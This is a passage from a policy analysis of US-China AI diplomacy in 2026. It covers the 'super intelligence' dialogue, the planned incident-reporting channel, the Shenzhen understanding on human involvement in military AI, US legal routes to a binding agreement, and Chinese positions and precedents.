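| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one | They agreed to establish one |

The most visible difference is the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. According to the White House, The Korea Times reports, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. Chinese officials have not adopted the term themselves. In Beijing's account of the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence".

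This is probably only a disagreement about vocabulary, since Trump intends to use the new term in all US documents. It could become a real problem if the governments ever wrote an agreement. "Super intelligence" might cover only the most powerful systems, whereas "artificial intelligence" includes software that sorts photographs, so an obligation to report incidents could apply to far fewer systems under the first term.

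Both governments' texts say the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views", which is the least ambitious form of engagement. Neither government mentioned rules, limits or a future agreement. The White House fact sheet was much more specific about trade than about AI. It said that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides had agreed on recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of goods in each direction.

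One other outcome is on a higher step but isn't about AI. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might help if an AI system caused a military incident. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a signing.

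On 28 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new mechanism mostly reflected the American preference for a limited approach built around safety and warnings, and whether it could become a framework for governing AI globally. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted to keep communicating with Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue and other channels, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance. Beijing thus presented the dialogue as a way to keep talking, and the UN as the main place for making rules.

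### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical agreement between the two governments, but most of its details are missing. Bessent pressed for it in New York and announced it before the summit began. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) recounts that a New York Times reporter was still asking the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm it on 24 September. Two days later, China included the channel in its own list.

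Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Little had changed seven weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

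These gaps matter because the hardest cases are those a government would prefer to keep quiet about. If thieves copied a powerful model from an American company, Beijing would want to know, since they might use it against Chinese banks. But Washington might not want to admit that the company's security had failed, or might suspect that the thieves worked for Beijing. A channel with no threshold for reporting would let Washington alone decide whether to tell Beijing.

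Private companies run most of these systems. A government can pass on a warning only if the company has told it what happened, so the channel also depends on reporting rules within each country.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working, so for now it counts only as an agreement to take the second step.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But Bessent described it in more than one way:

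- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first promise is far broader than the other two. A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an operator would break it, but would probably be consistent with the third, because stopping one missile is not a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a general approves the plan and software carries it out. Almost any government could accept the weakest version, because no military leadership is known to want software to start a war by itself.

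The Chinese account does not contain this agreement. In the fullest version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The readout presents this as Xi's own position rather than something the two leaders agreed, and it doesn't mention weapons or military operations in connection with AI. In the same account, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention any military agreement either.

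According to Yang and Wang, both leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. AI might be part of such a plan, but this isn't in the readout.

Neither government appears to have published a text of the military understanding. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Official readouts are selective, so Xi may well have agreed and Beijing may have preferred not to publicize it. This is plausible because China had accepted something similar about nuclear weapons. Alternatively, Xi may have said something general about human control that Bessent remembered as a military promise. Both governments' statements from Lima in 2024 contained the same nuclear promise, whereas the only evidence for the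 broader 2026 promise is an American official's interview.

### The November round

Both September texts promised another session of the 2026 AI dialogue around November. No public record shows that it took place as a separate meeting, and by 5 December neither government appeared to have published a date, a participant list or a result.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would have been more technical than anything either government has described so far. Singer had recommended something similar in May, a narrow discussion of how to test models for extreme risks.

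Officials may have held the session on the sidelines of the summit without announcing it. He Lifeng attended the presidents' meeting, according to Yang and Wang, and Bessent was on the trip, so the two men who had led the New York talks could easily have continued them. Alternatively, the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the next exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House's phrase "by November" referred to the Shenzhen summit. Or the session may have been delayed, as the one planned for early summer was.

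Outsiders can't tell whether Washington and Beijing have a working dialogue that they keep secret, or whether the dialogue in November amounted to a few sentences between two presidents who also had Taiwan and trade to discuss. It is therefore risky to cite the dialogue's existence as evidence of progress.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The remaining business seems to be mostly trade. AsiaOne mentions final decisions on the tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. Neither government has publicly promised an AI agreement there, though the leaders could announce that the incident channel is open or put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

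### Is any of this legally binding?

What Washington and Beijing have agreed is almost certainly not legally binding. The declarations and leaders' statements are worded as political commitments. The September texts report that the governments agreed to set up arrangements, but don't specify either side's obligations afterwards. A detailed agreement on the incident channel could create legal duties, such as answering a call or reporting certain accidents, but neither side has said that it intends this.

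The Shenzhen understanding is a slightly harder case. It has no text, but states can bind themselves orally. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to it. But the minister had written down his assurance, and Norway did not deny that he had given it. For Shenzhen, there is one side's summary, in several versions, of an understanding the other side has not publicly confirmed, and no court would find an intention to be bound in that.

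There is a small chance that a binding text exists but hasn't been published yet. American law requires the State Department to report new international agreements to Congress and, with some exceptions, to publish them within 120 days after they take effect. If an agreement took effect at the end of the Washington summit, the deadline for publishing it would be late January 2027. But the two governments publicised a coal purchase, so it would be odd for them to hide their first AI treaty.

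Neither government seems to have described any of these items as a step towards a binding agreement. The closest American phrase is Bessent's "AI protocols" in May. A protocol can be a treaty, like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, or a procedure, and Bessent's later talk of best practices and alerts suggests he meant a procedure. In November he said the two countries would need to take up new areas of risk management as the technology advanced, which leaves room for the dialogue to grow, but he didn't specify what it might become.

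*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese state-run news site China Economic Net, suggested that the two countries could use the dialogue to help build global rules for AI. That is a little more ambitious than the official line, but the commentary doesn't say that the rules should be binding, and state media commentary isn't a negotiating position.

The two governments can reach binding agreements when they want to. In January 2020 they signed a trade deal with detailed purchase commitments and a procedure for resolving disputes. In December 2024, a month after the nuclear statement, they renewed their scientific cooperation agreement for five years. American officials insisted on limiting the new version to basic research, and it excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

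## Would Washington enter binding AI talks?

Whether Washington would enter binding AI talks depends on what they would cover. The Trump administration has rejected global rules for AI and any measure that would slow American developers. It has not publicly rejected a narrow binding agreement with China, such as a legal duty to report serious accidents, but there is no sign that anyone has offered it one.

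The answer also varies across the government. President Trump mostly wants to win the AI race, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to exchange safety practices with Beijing. The Commerce Department restricts Chinese access to chips, and the security agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. Requests from members of Congress range from a mutual pause to no arms-control deal at all.

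### What Trump has ruled out

Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, two days before he received Xi at the White House. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also said the United States led China "by a lot" in the AI race and would stay ahead. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he has long dismissed.

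Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were heading to the UN to ask for oversight. So in opposing oversight, Trump was not simply repeating what the industry had told him.

On the day of the White House meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he would keep opposing guardrails. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that on 19 November, a few hours before he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

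His administration had held this position from the start. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

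Most of these statements don't bear directly on a deal with China. The UN speech was about supervision by an international body, which a bilateral agreement wouldn't need. The September post is too vague to rule out much, since Trump could have meant the amount of regulation or the size of America's lead. The Shenzhen speech is the broadest, but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that Trump didn't identify any particular rule. He also told the audience that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. According to Bessent, Trump agreed with Xi later that day that humans must be involved in major military operations.

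Trump thus seems willing to make promises about how governments use AI, but he has consistently refused anything that might slow the companies down, as a treaty capping the computing power used to train a model would. A duty to warn Beijing when thieves steal a model would not slow them directly, but even this modest duty would probably need a domestic reporting rule, which Trump might regard as robust regulation.

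### What Bessent offers instead

Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer run the talks with China. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi and Caputo, 2026), quotes a senior official calling them "the point guys on China." Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting the same month, so responsibility for AI diplomacy is divided even within the cabinet.

Bessent is more interested in cooperation than Trump is, but he starts from the same premise. Discussing the planned AI protocol in May, he said it was "of utmost importance" to keep America's lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

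By September he was telling Axios that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks". He expected the talks to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models probably matter to him because the strongest are Chinese, and nobody can recall a model once a criminal has downloaded it. If so, Washington wants something that only Beijing can deliver.

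His speech in New York on 10 November is the fullest public statement of what the administration hopes to get from the 2026 AI dialogue. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the purpose is to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He offered an exchange of testing methods and another on keeping human judgement in command of the technology, but he proposed no inspections and no limit on what either country may build. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

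Bessent told the same audience that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Personal diplomacy can produce promises quickly, as the three summits of 2026 did. But two leaders who settle things in person have little use for a treaty, whose main advantage is that it can stay in force after they leave office.

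The White House has gradually given the talks more prominence. Bessent praised them after the May summit in Beijing, but the White House fact sheet on that summit apparently left them out. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation analysis, Harding (2026) finds 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry in the fact sheet, but nothing on AI. The September fact sheet had two AI items.

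Washington's decision to talk at all is the best evidence that it might one day negotiate, because officials in the same administration had shown little interest in talks when it took office. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a government that discusses guardrails in private while its president rejects them in public. However, a government's motives for talking can be entirely different from its motives for accepting binding limits, so it would be a mistake to treat willingness to talk as a weaker form of willingness to be bound.

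*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports one such motive from Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. She told an Asia Society event that talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it fails, and that without them the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. That is a good reason to hold meetings for as long as Beijing will attend, but not a reason to sign an agreement.

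### Chips and copying

Most of what Washington does about Chinese AI doesn't need China's consent. Chinese developers had been renting computing power abroad that they could not build at home. A Commerce Department rule now requires licences for advanced American chips in foreign data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Business Standard lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the places affected.

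Controls like these weaken the case for negotiating limits. If American officials believe they are ahead and can slow China down by themselves, a treaty that slowed both countries would hold the United States back and gain it little. They would have more reason to bargain if the controls failed or China caught up.

American policy on chips is less consistent than the November rule suggests. In May, Senate Foreign Relations Democrats complained that the administration had approved sales of advanced chips to Alibaba and Tencent and seemed to be encouraging them. An administration that cared only about its lead in AI would probably not have done that, so Trump evidently weighs the lead against sales and good relations. He might trade some of it away, though perhaps for soybean purchases rather than AI safety commitments.

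The security agencies have a different complaint, about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi arrived, three of the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, and that one American official said Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress.

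The dispute over distillation makes binding talks less likely because it gives Americans another reason to distrust Chinese promises. But it also gives Washington something to ask for. Chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from sending questions to an American model through borrowed accounts, but Beijing could order it to stop. The non-binding 2015 promise on commercial hacking followed a similar dispute, after the Obama administration had prepared sanctions. Distillation would be at least as hard to police as hacking, since a question sent to train a rival model looks much like any other question.

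### Restricting American models

The administration has held back American AI when it saw a security reason to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

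The June episode is good evidence that Washington will restrict AI models, which contradicts the idea that Trump would never accept any restraint on AI. It shows that officials can act against a leading company within days and have the legal powers to do so. But it is weak evidence that Washington would let Beijing have a say in such restrictions. A restriction that Washington can lift after 19 days is very different from one it has promised to a rival. Export controls also keep technology from foreigners, so the officials who imposed them may have been protecting the American lead.

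The formal review system remains voluntary. An executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. In early August the administration said it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it didn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026).

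Testing is voluntary in the United States, so Washington would have to require it of American companies by law before it could commit to Beijing that every frontier model would be tested. Bessent proposes an exchange of best practices, which wouldn't need such a law. Even so, it's unclear how freely American officials could discuss testing with their Chinese counterparts when they won't publish their own framework.

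### What members of Congress want

The most ambitious request from Congress came on 23 September, when 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump. They asked him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical ways to check compliance, and to consider a mutual pause. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) notes that they compared the task to nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union. In a letter five days earlier, House Democrats had asked only for sustained dialogue.

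On the same day as the senators' letter, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require it to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements on a ban. Roll Call reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

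Republicans have shown less interest in a formal deal, but not all of them have rejected one. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma supported the administration's talks in May "just so there is some kind of international agreement", he told Semafor. On the right outside Congress, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI used the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* to urge Trump and Xi to agree on a treaty. But Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he doubted China could be trusted and feared talks would lead to intellectual property theft.

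Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has made the most careful case against binding talks. In a letter to five senior officials, included in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he takes the dangers seriously and questions whether anyone can yet control very powerful AI. But he dismisses an arms-control deal as naive, arguing that China has broken earlier commitments and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He also wants America to be the first to build AI that can improve AI by itself, and a mutual pause would hinder that.

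Banks proposes a test for any engagement. If a policy would be in America's interest even if China cheated, it is worth asking China to do the same. Better protection against model theft would pass, as would a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents to their own government. A mutual pause would fail, because the United States would fall behind if it paused and China did not.

This test excludes most of the cases arms control is meant for. States usually need a binding agreement when each would accept a limit only if the other did too, and Banks rules out those cases. Supporters of dialogue have reached a similar position. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called "parallel" action, in which neither side tests its models or restrains development merely because the other agrees to. Both approaches could make AI safer, but they leave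 the two governments little to put in a treaty.

Some supporters of talks also want to keep China behind. Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed the talks in May but warned that they must not become a "Trojan Horse for technological surrender". Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth signed that statement and, four months later, the letter asking for a formal agreement. Shortly before the Beijing summit, 16 senators from both parties backed a resolution on the growing threat from China, according to *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). Espionage allegations involving the chipmaker Nvidia have since strengthened those who want tighter export controls.

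These letters and proposals don't oblige Trump to do anything, but they do show that binding talks would have some defenders in Congress, mostly Democrats.

### Three ways to make an agreement binding

American law offers three main routes to a binding international agreement. The resulting agreements are equally binding under international law, but the routes require very different amounts of political support.

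| Route | Who must approve | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, approved 71–26 in 2010 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses, and in practice usually 60 senators | The 1972 interim agreement limiting US and Soviet missiles |
| Executive agreement | The president, within existing powers | The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and the January 2020 trade deal with China |

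The treaty route looks close to hopeless for now. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator votes, and Van Hollen's letter had 17 signatures. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate has rejected treaties that would have required far less of the country. In 2012, a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on existing American law, fell five votes short.

Approval by both houses is easier but still requires support from both parties. It would be the natural route for a deal that needed new domestic rules, because the same bill could approve the agreement and impose the rules on companies. Such a deal might have a chance after a frightening accident. In the current mood, members of Congress would probably try to add chip controls that Beijing would refuse.

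Trump would need almost no one else's support to take the executive route. He could make the incident channel legally binding through a short agreement on what each side must report and how quickly. The US and Soviet navies made a similar agreement in 1972 on how their ships should behave near each other. The Senate did not vote on that agreement, and Congress did not vote on Trump's 2020 trade deal with China.

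The law limits what a president can do alone. A 1961 statute bars agreements that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes legislation. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI model is an armament, but a serious limit on military AI would invite the objection that it needs such approval. An executive agreement also generally can't create new duties for private companies. The president would have to rely on existing powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

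Congress can also obstruct an AI agreement. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission, and it could similarly restrict spending on an AI agreement. A later president could also withdraw, though the same is true of treaties. The Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019.

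The vote count matters less for the worry about displacement than it would for a forecast of a treaty. The baseline is the chance that binding talks begin, and no American law requires a vote before a president opens negotiations. Congress affects what the president can credibly offer, but he decides whether to start. The American side of the baseline therefore depends to an unusual degree on one person, whose views on China have changed before.

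### Global rules or a narrow deal?

American leaders have repeatedly and plainly refused global rules, but they don't object to all international coordination. Curi and Caputo report that at a G7 press conference in June, AI executives and the administration discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. Trump seems to mind foreigners supervising American companies more than common standards, particularly if Americans write those standards.

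The Trump administration has also refused limits on AI development, and negotiating with Beijing alone wouldn't change that. Trump rejects such limits because he wants to stay ahead of China, and this objection applies most strongly to a deal with China. There is little evidence that he would agree with Xi to limit how powerful models may become. Some writers hope he would accept terms from Xi that he would reject at the UN, because they think his hostility to the UN is about the forum.

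The evidence that Washington would refuse binding talks does not extend to narrower obligations. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening on the most dangerous risks, and the incident channel falls within that opening. Washington has accepted the idea of warning Beijing about accidents, and the president could make that promise binding with a signature. But he could have tried to do so in September and apparently didn't, perhaps because the administration prefers arrangements it can drop.

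The Trump administration will start binding talks on limits to AI development with a probability of perhaps 1% or 2%, and on a narrow duty such as incident reporting with a probability nearer 10%. These are rough guesses, and they cover only about two years of a five-year baseline because Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could be a Democrat who agrees with Van Hollen or a Republican who agrees with Banks.

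American leaders' stated reasons for refusing binding talks don't depend on unofficial dialogue. Trump wants to win a race, Banks expects China to cheat, and neither has suggested that meetings of scientists make a treaty unnecessary. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but the chip rules suggest that the wish to stay ahead is sincere. Unofficial dialogue therefore has almost nothing to displace in Washington on development limits while Trump is president. It might have a little to displace on incident reporting, because the administration appears indifferent, rather than opposed, to making an agreement on reporting legally binding, and outside experts could more plausibly influence an indifferent administration.

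## Would Beijing enter binding AI talks?

Beijing would probably consider a narrow binding duty that applied equally to both countries, such as reporting serious AI accidents. It would probably refuse inspections or limits on AI development while American export controls keep its companies short of advanced chips. Nobody has tested either guess, because Washington doesn't appear to have made an offer.

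Chinese leaders sound much keener on rules than Trump does. They have called for global governance of AI since 2023, and Xi Jinping often says that AI must stay under human control. But most of Beijing's proposals contain no rules that would constrain China.

### What China has proposed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China called on all countries to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their risk, and be prudent about military uses. It also condemned countries that disrupt AI supply chains through monopoly or coercion, which was plainly a complaint about American export controls. Geopolitechs notes that Beijing wanted the UN to play the central role and rules to rest on "broad consensus", so that no small group of countries could write them. The initiative consists of recommendations, and the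 one on supply chains, which would require the most immediate change, is directed at the United States.

In July 2025 China published a longer plan, which Xinhua carried in full as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan describes AI as an "international public good" and covers data, energy, standards and help for poorer countries as well as safety. On safety, Beijing proposed risk assessments, shared information about threats and emergency responses, but set no deadlines or penalties.

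At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Officials said it would supplement the UN and let each member develop AI to suit its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). A year later, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more soon joined.

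WAICO is some evidence that Beijing will sign binding agreements on AI, since states normally create intergovernmental organisations by treaty and China has therefore probably signed one already. But the official account of the agreement contains only aims and principles, with no limit on what members may build. China led the project without US participation. It could have proposed a duty to test models or report accidents, and accepted it too, but apparently didn't. It may simply have wanted many members quickly, and most of those that joined don't build frontier models anyway.

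Xi addressed the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he asks countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He also asks them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", another reference to export controls. His specific pledges are all for aid. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, open AI centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system.

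Xi has since taken the same message to Trump in person. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, The Business Times reported. He repeated it in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua. Human control is a good principle, but it doesn't specify how powerful a model may be or who gets to check it, and almost any company would say its models meet it.

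China has proposed at least one legally binding ban. In 2018 it told a UN meeting on conventional weapons that it wanted a treaty against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It later listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon. The proposed ban also covered use but not development, so China could have signed it and continued nearly everything it was doing.

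### How Chinese scholars see the 2026 talks

Chinese scholars mostly want the talks to be narrow and practical. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that holds unofficial talks with Brookings. She proposes voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides would consider unacceptable, a technical working group that meets regularly, and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

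Xiao also criticises her own government, which is less common. She writes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks and has let Washington shape much of it. This is odd for a government that has been asking for AI rules for three years. If Beijing badly wanted an agreement, it would probably have published at least a list of subjects.

According to AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would welcome a mutual exchange of accident reports and testing methods, but says China won't accept "being folded passively into" reviews or compliance rules that the United States alone has defined. She also wants poorer countries to have a say. She objects to the United States setting the terms alone, which leaves room for checks that the two governments design together.

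Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, would extend the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and take it to the UN. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, takes the most ambitious view in AI Safety China's survey. It warns in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States have the means to push the world towards effective governance.

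None of these scholars seems to have called for a binding US–China treaty. That is only weak evidence about what Beijing would accept, since Chinese scholars rarely advocate agreements that go far beyond their government's position. These scholars were also commenting on talks that were never meant to produce a treaty.

### Suspicion that safety means containment

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted that the September summit would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no movement on export controls, according to Asia Times (2026). Chen thought the Americans wanted global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. The prediction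 about the summit was fairly accurate.

Some American proposals give Beijing good reason to be suspicious. The agreements Chris McGuire wants would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, in the words MacCarthy and Schonander quote. A Chinese negotiator would notice that only the American constraints are called modest. Since Bessent ties the talks to America's lead, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to set the rules while it is ahead.

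Relations over AI got worse during the summer of 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI firms, and China's commerce ministry complained of AI hegemonism. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao, who recounts these events, asked both governments not to impose new sanctions just before a dialogue. Five days later, American security agencies made their distillation accusations. Xi still came to Washington and his government agreed to the 2026 AI dialogue, so Beijing is evidently willing to talk despite the distrust.

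It probably does affect what Beijing would sign. If the other side is acting in bad faith, a promise to exchange views does little harm, but a legal limit could do lasting damage. Bessent's focus on keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists avoids this problem. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls this focus a mutually acceptable account of a shared threat, because it doesn't constrain what either state does.

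### The nuclear precedent

China's record on nuclear weapons is the best guide to how it treats limits when it is the weaker party. In 1963 it denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, and it tested its first bomb the next year. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, eight weeks after its own last test. The timing suggests that Beijing prefers to accept limits after it has what it needs.

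China has also changed its conditions for joining nuclear disarmament. In 1982 it said that all nuclear states should join once the Americans and Soviets had stopped testing and building weapons and had halved their arsenals. By the end of the decade, as real cuts came closer, it was asking instead for "drastic" reductions, without saying how large. The United States and Russia have since cut their arsenals by far more than half, and China has not joined them.

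In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first arms control talks in almost five years. Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. China used the suspension to punish Washington over a separate issue, and it could do the same with AI talks.

The latest evidence is the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump has wanted three-way nuclear cuts since his first term, but China has always refused on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher's *Trump,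 Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) dismissed it as the work of three leaders who don't want to answer to anyone or be bound by treaty limits.

The nuclear precedent is less discouraging for AI because China's AI models are close behind America's, whereas it has several hundred warheads against several thousand American ones. According to Fudan University, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. China is much further behind in advanced chips, so its attitude to a limit may depend on what the limit covers. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American advantage. An equal ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, set higher than Chinese companies can reach today, would at first constrain only the Americans, so Beijing might quite like it and Washington would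 reject it.

Beijing would also have a strong reason to keep inspectors out, even if it meant to obey an agreement. Asia Times reports that Chinese firms have imported banned Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies. An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre, perhaps to check a limit on training, could find evidence of these imports.

China doesn't refuse inspections on principle, though. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have visited its chemical plants ever since. The United States and most other countries accept the same inspections, and China wasn't racing anyone to build better chemical weapons. Equality seems to matter a good deal to Beijing. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the AI dialogue to contribute to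 a relationship built on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Xi repeated those words in Shenzhen.

### Chips for safety

The most obvious way to get more from Beijing would be to offer it something it wants. Beijing has objected to export controls since the Geneva talks, and scholars at Fudan call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether each side is sincere about AI talks.

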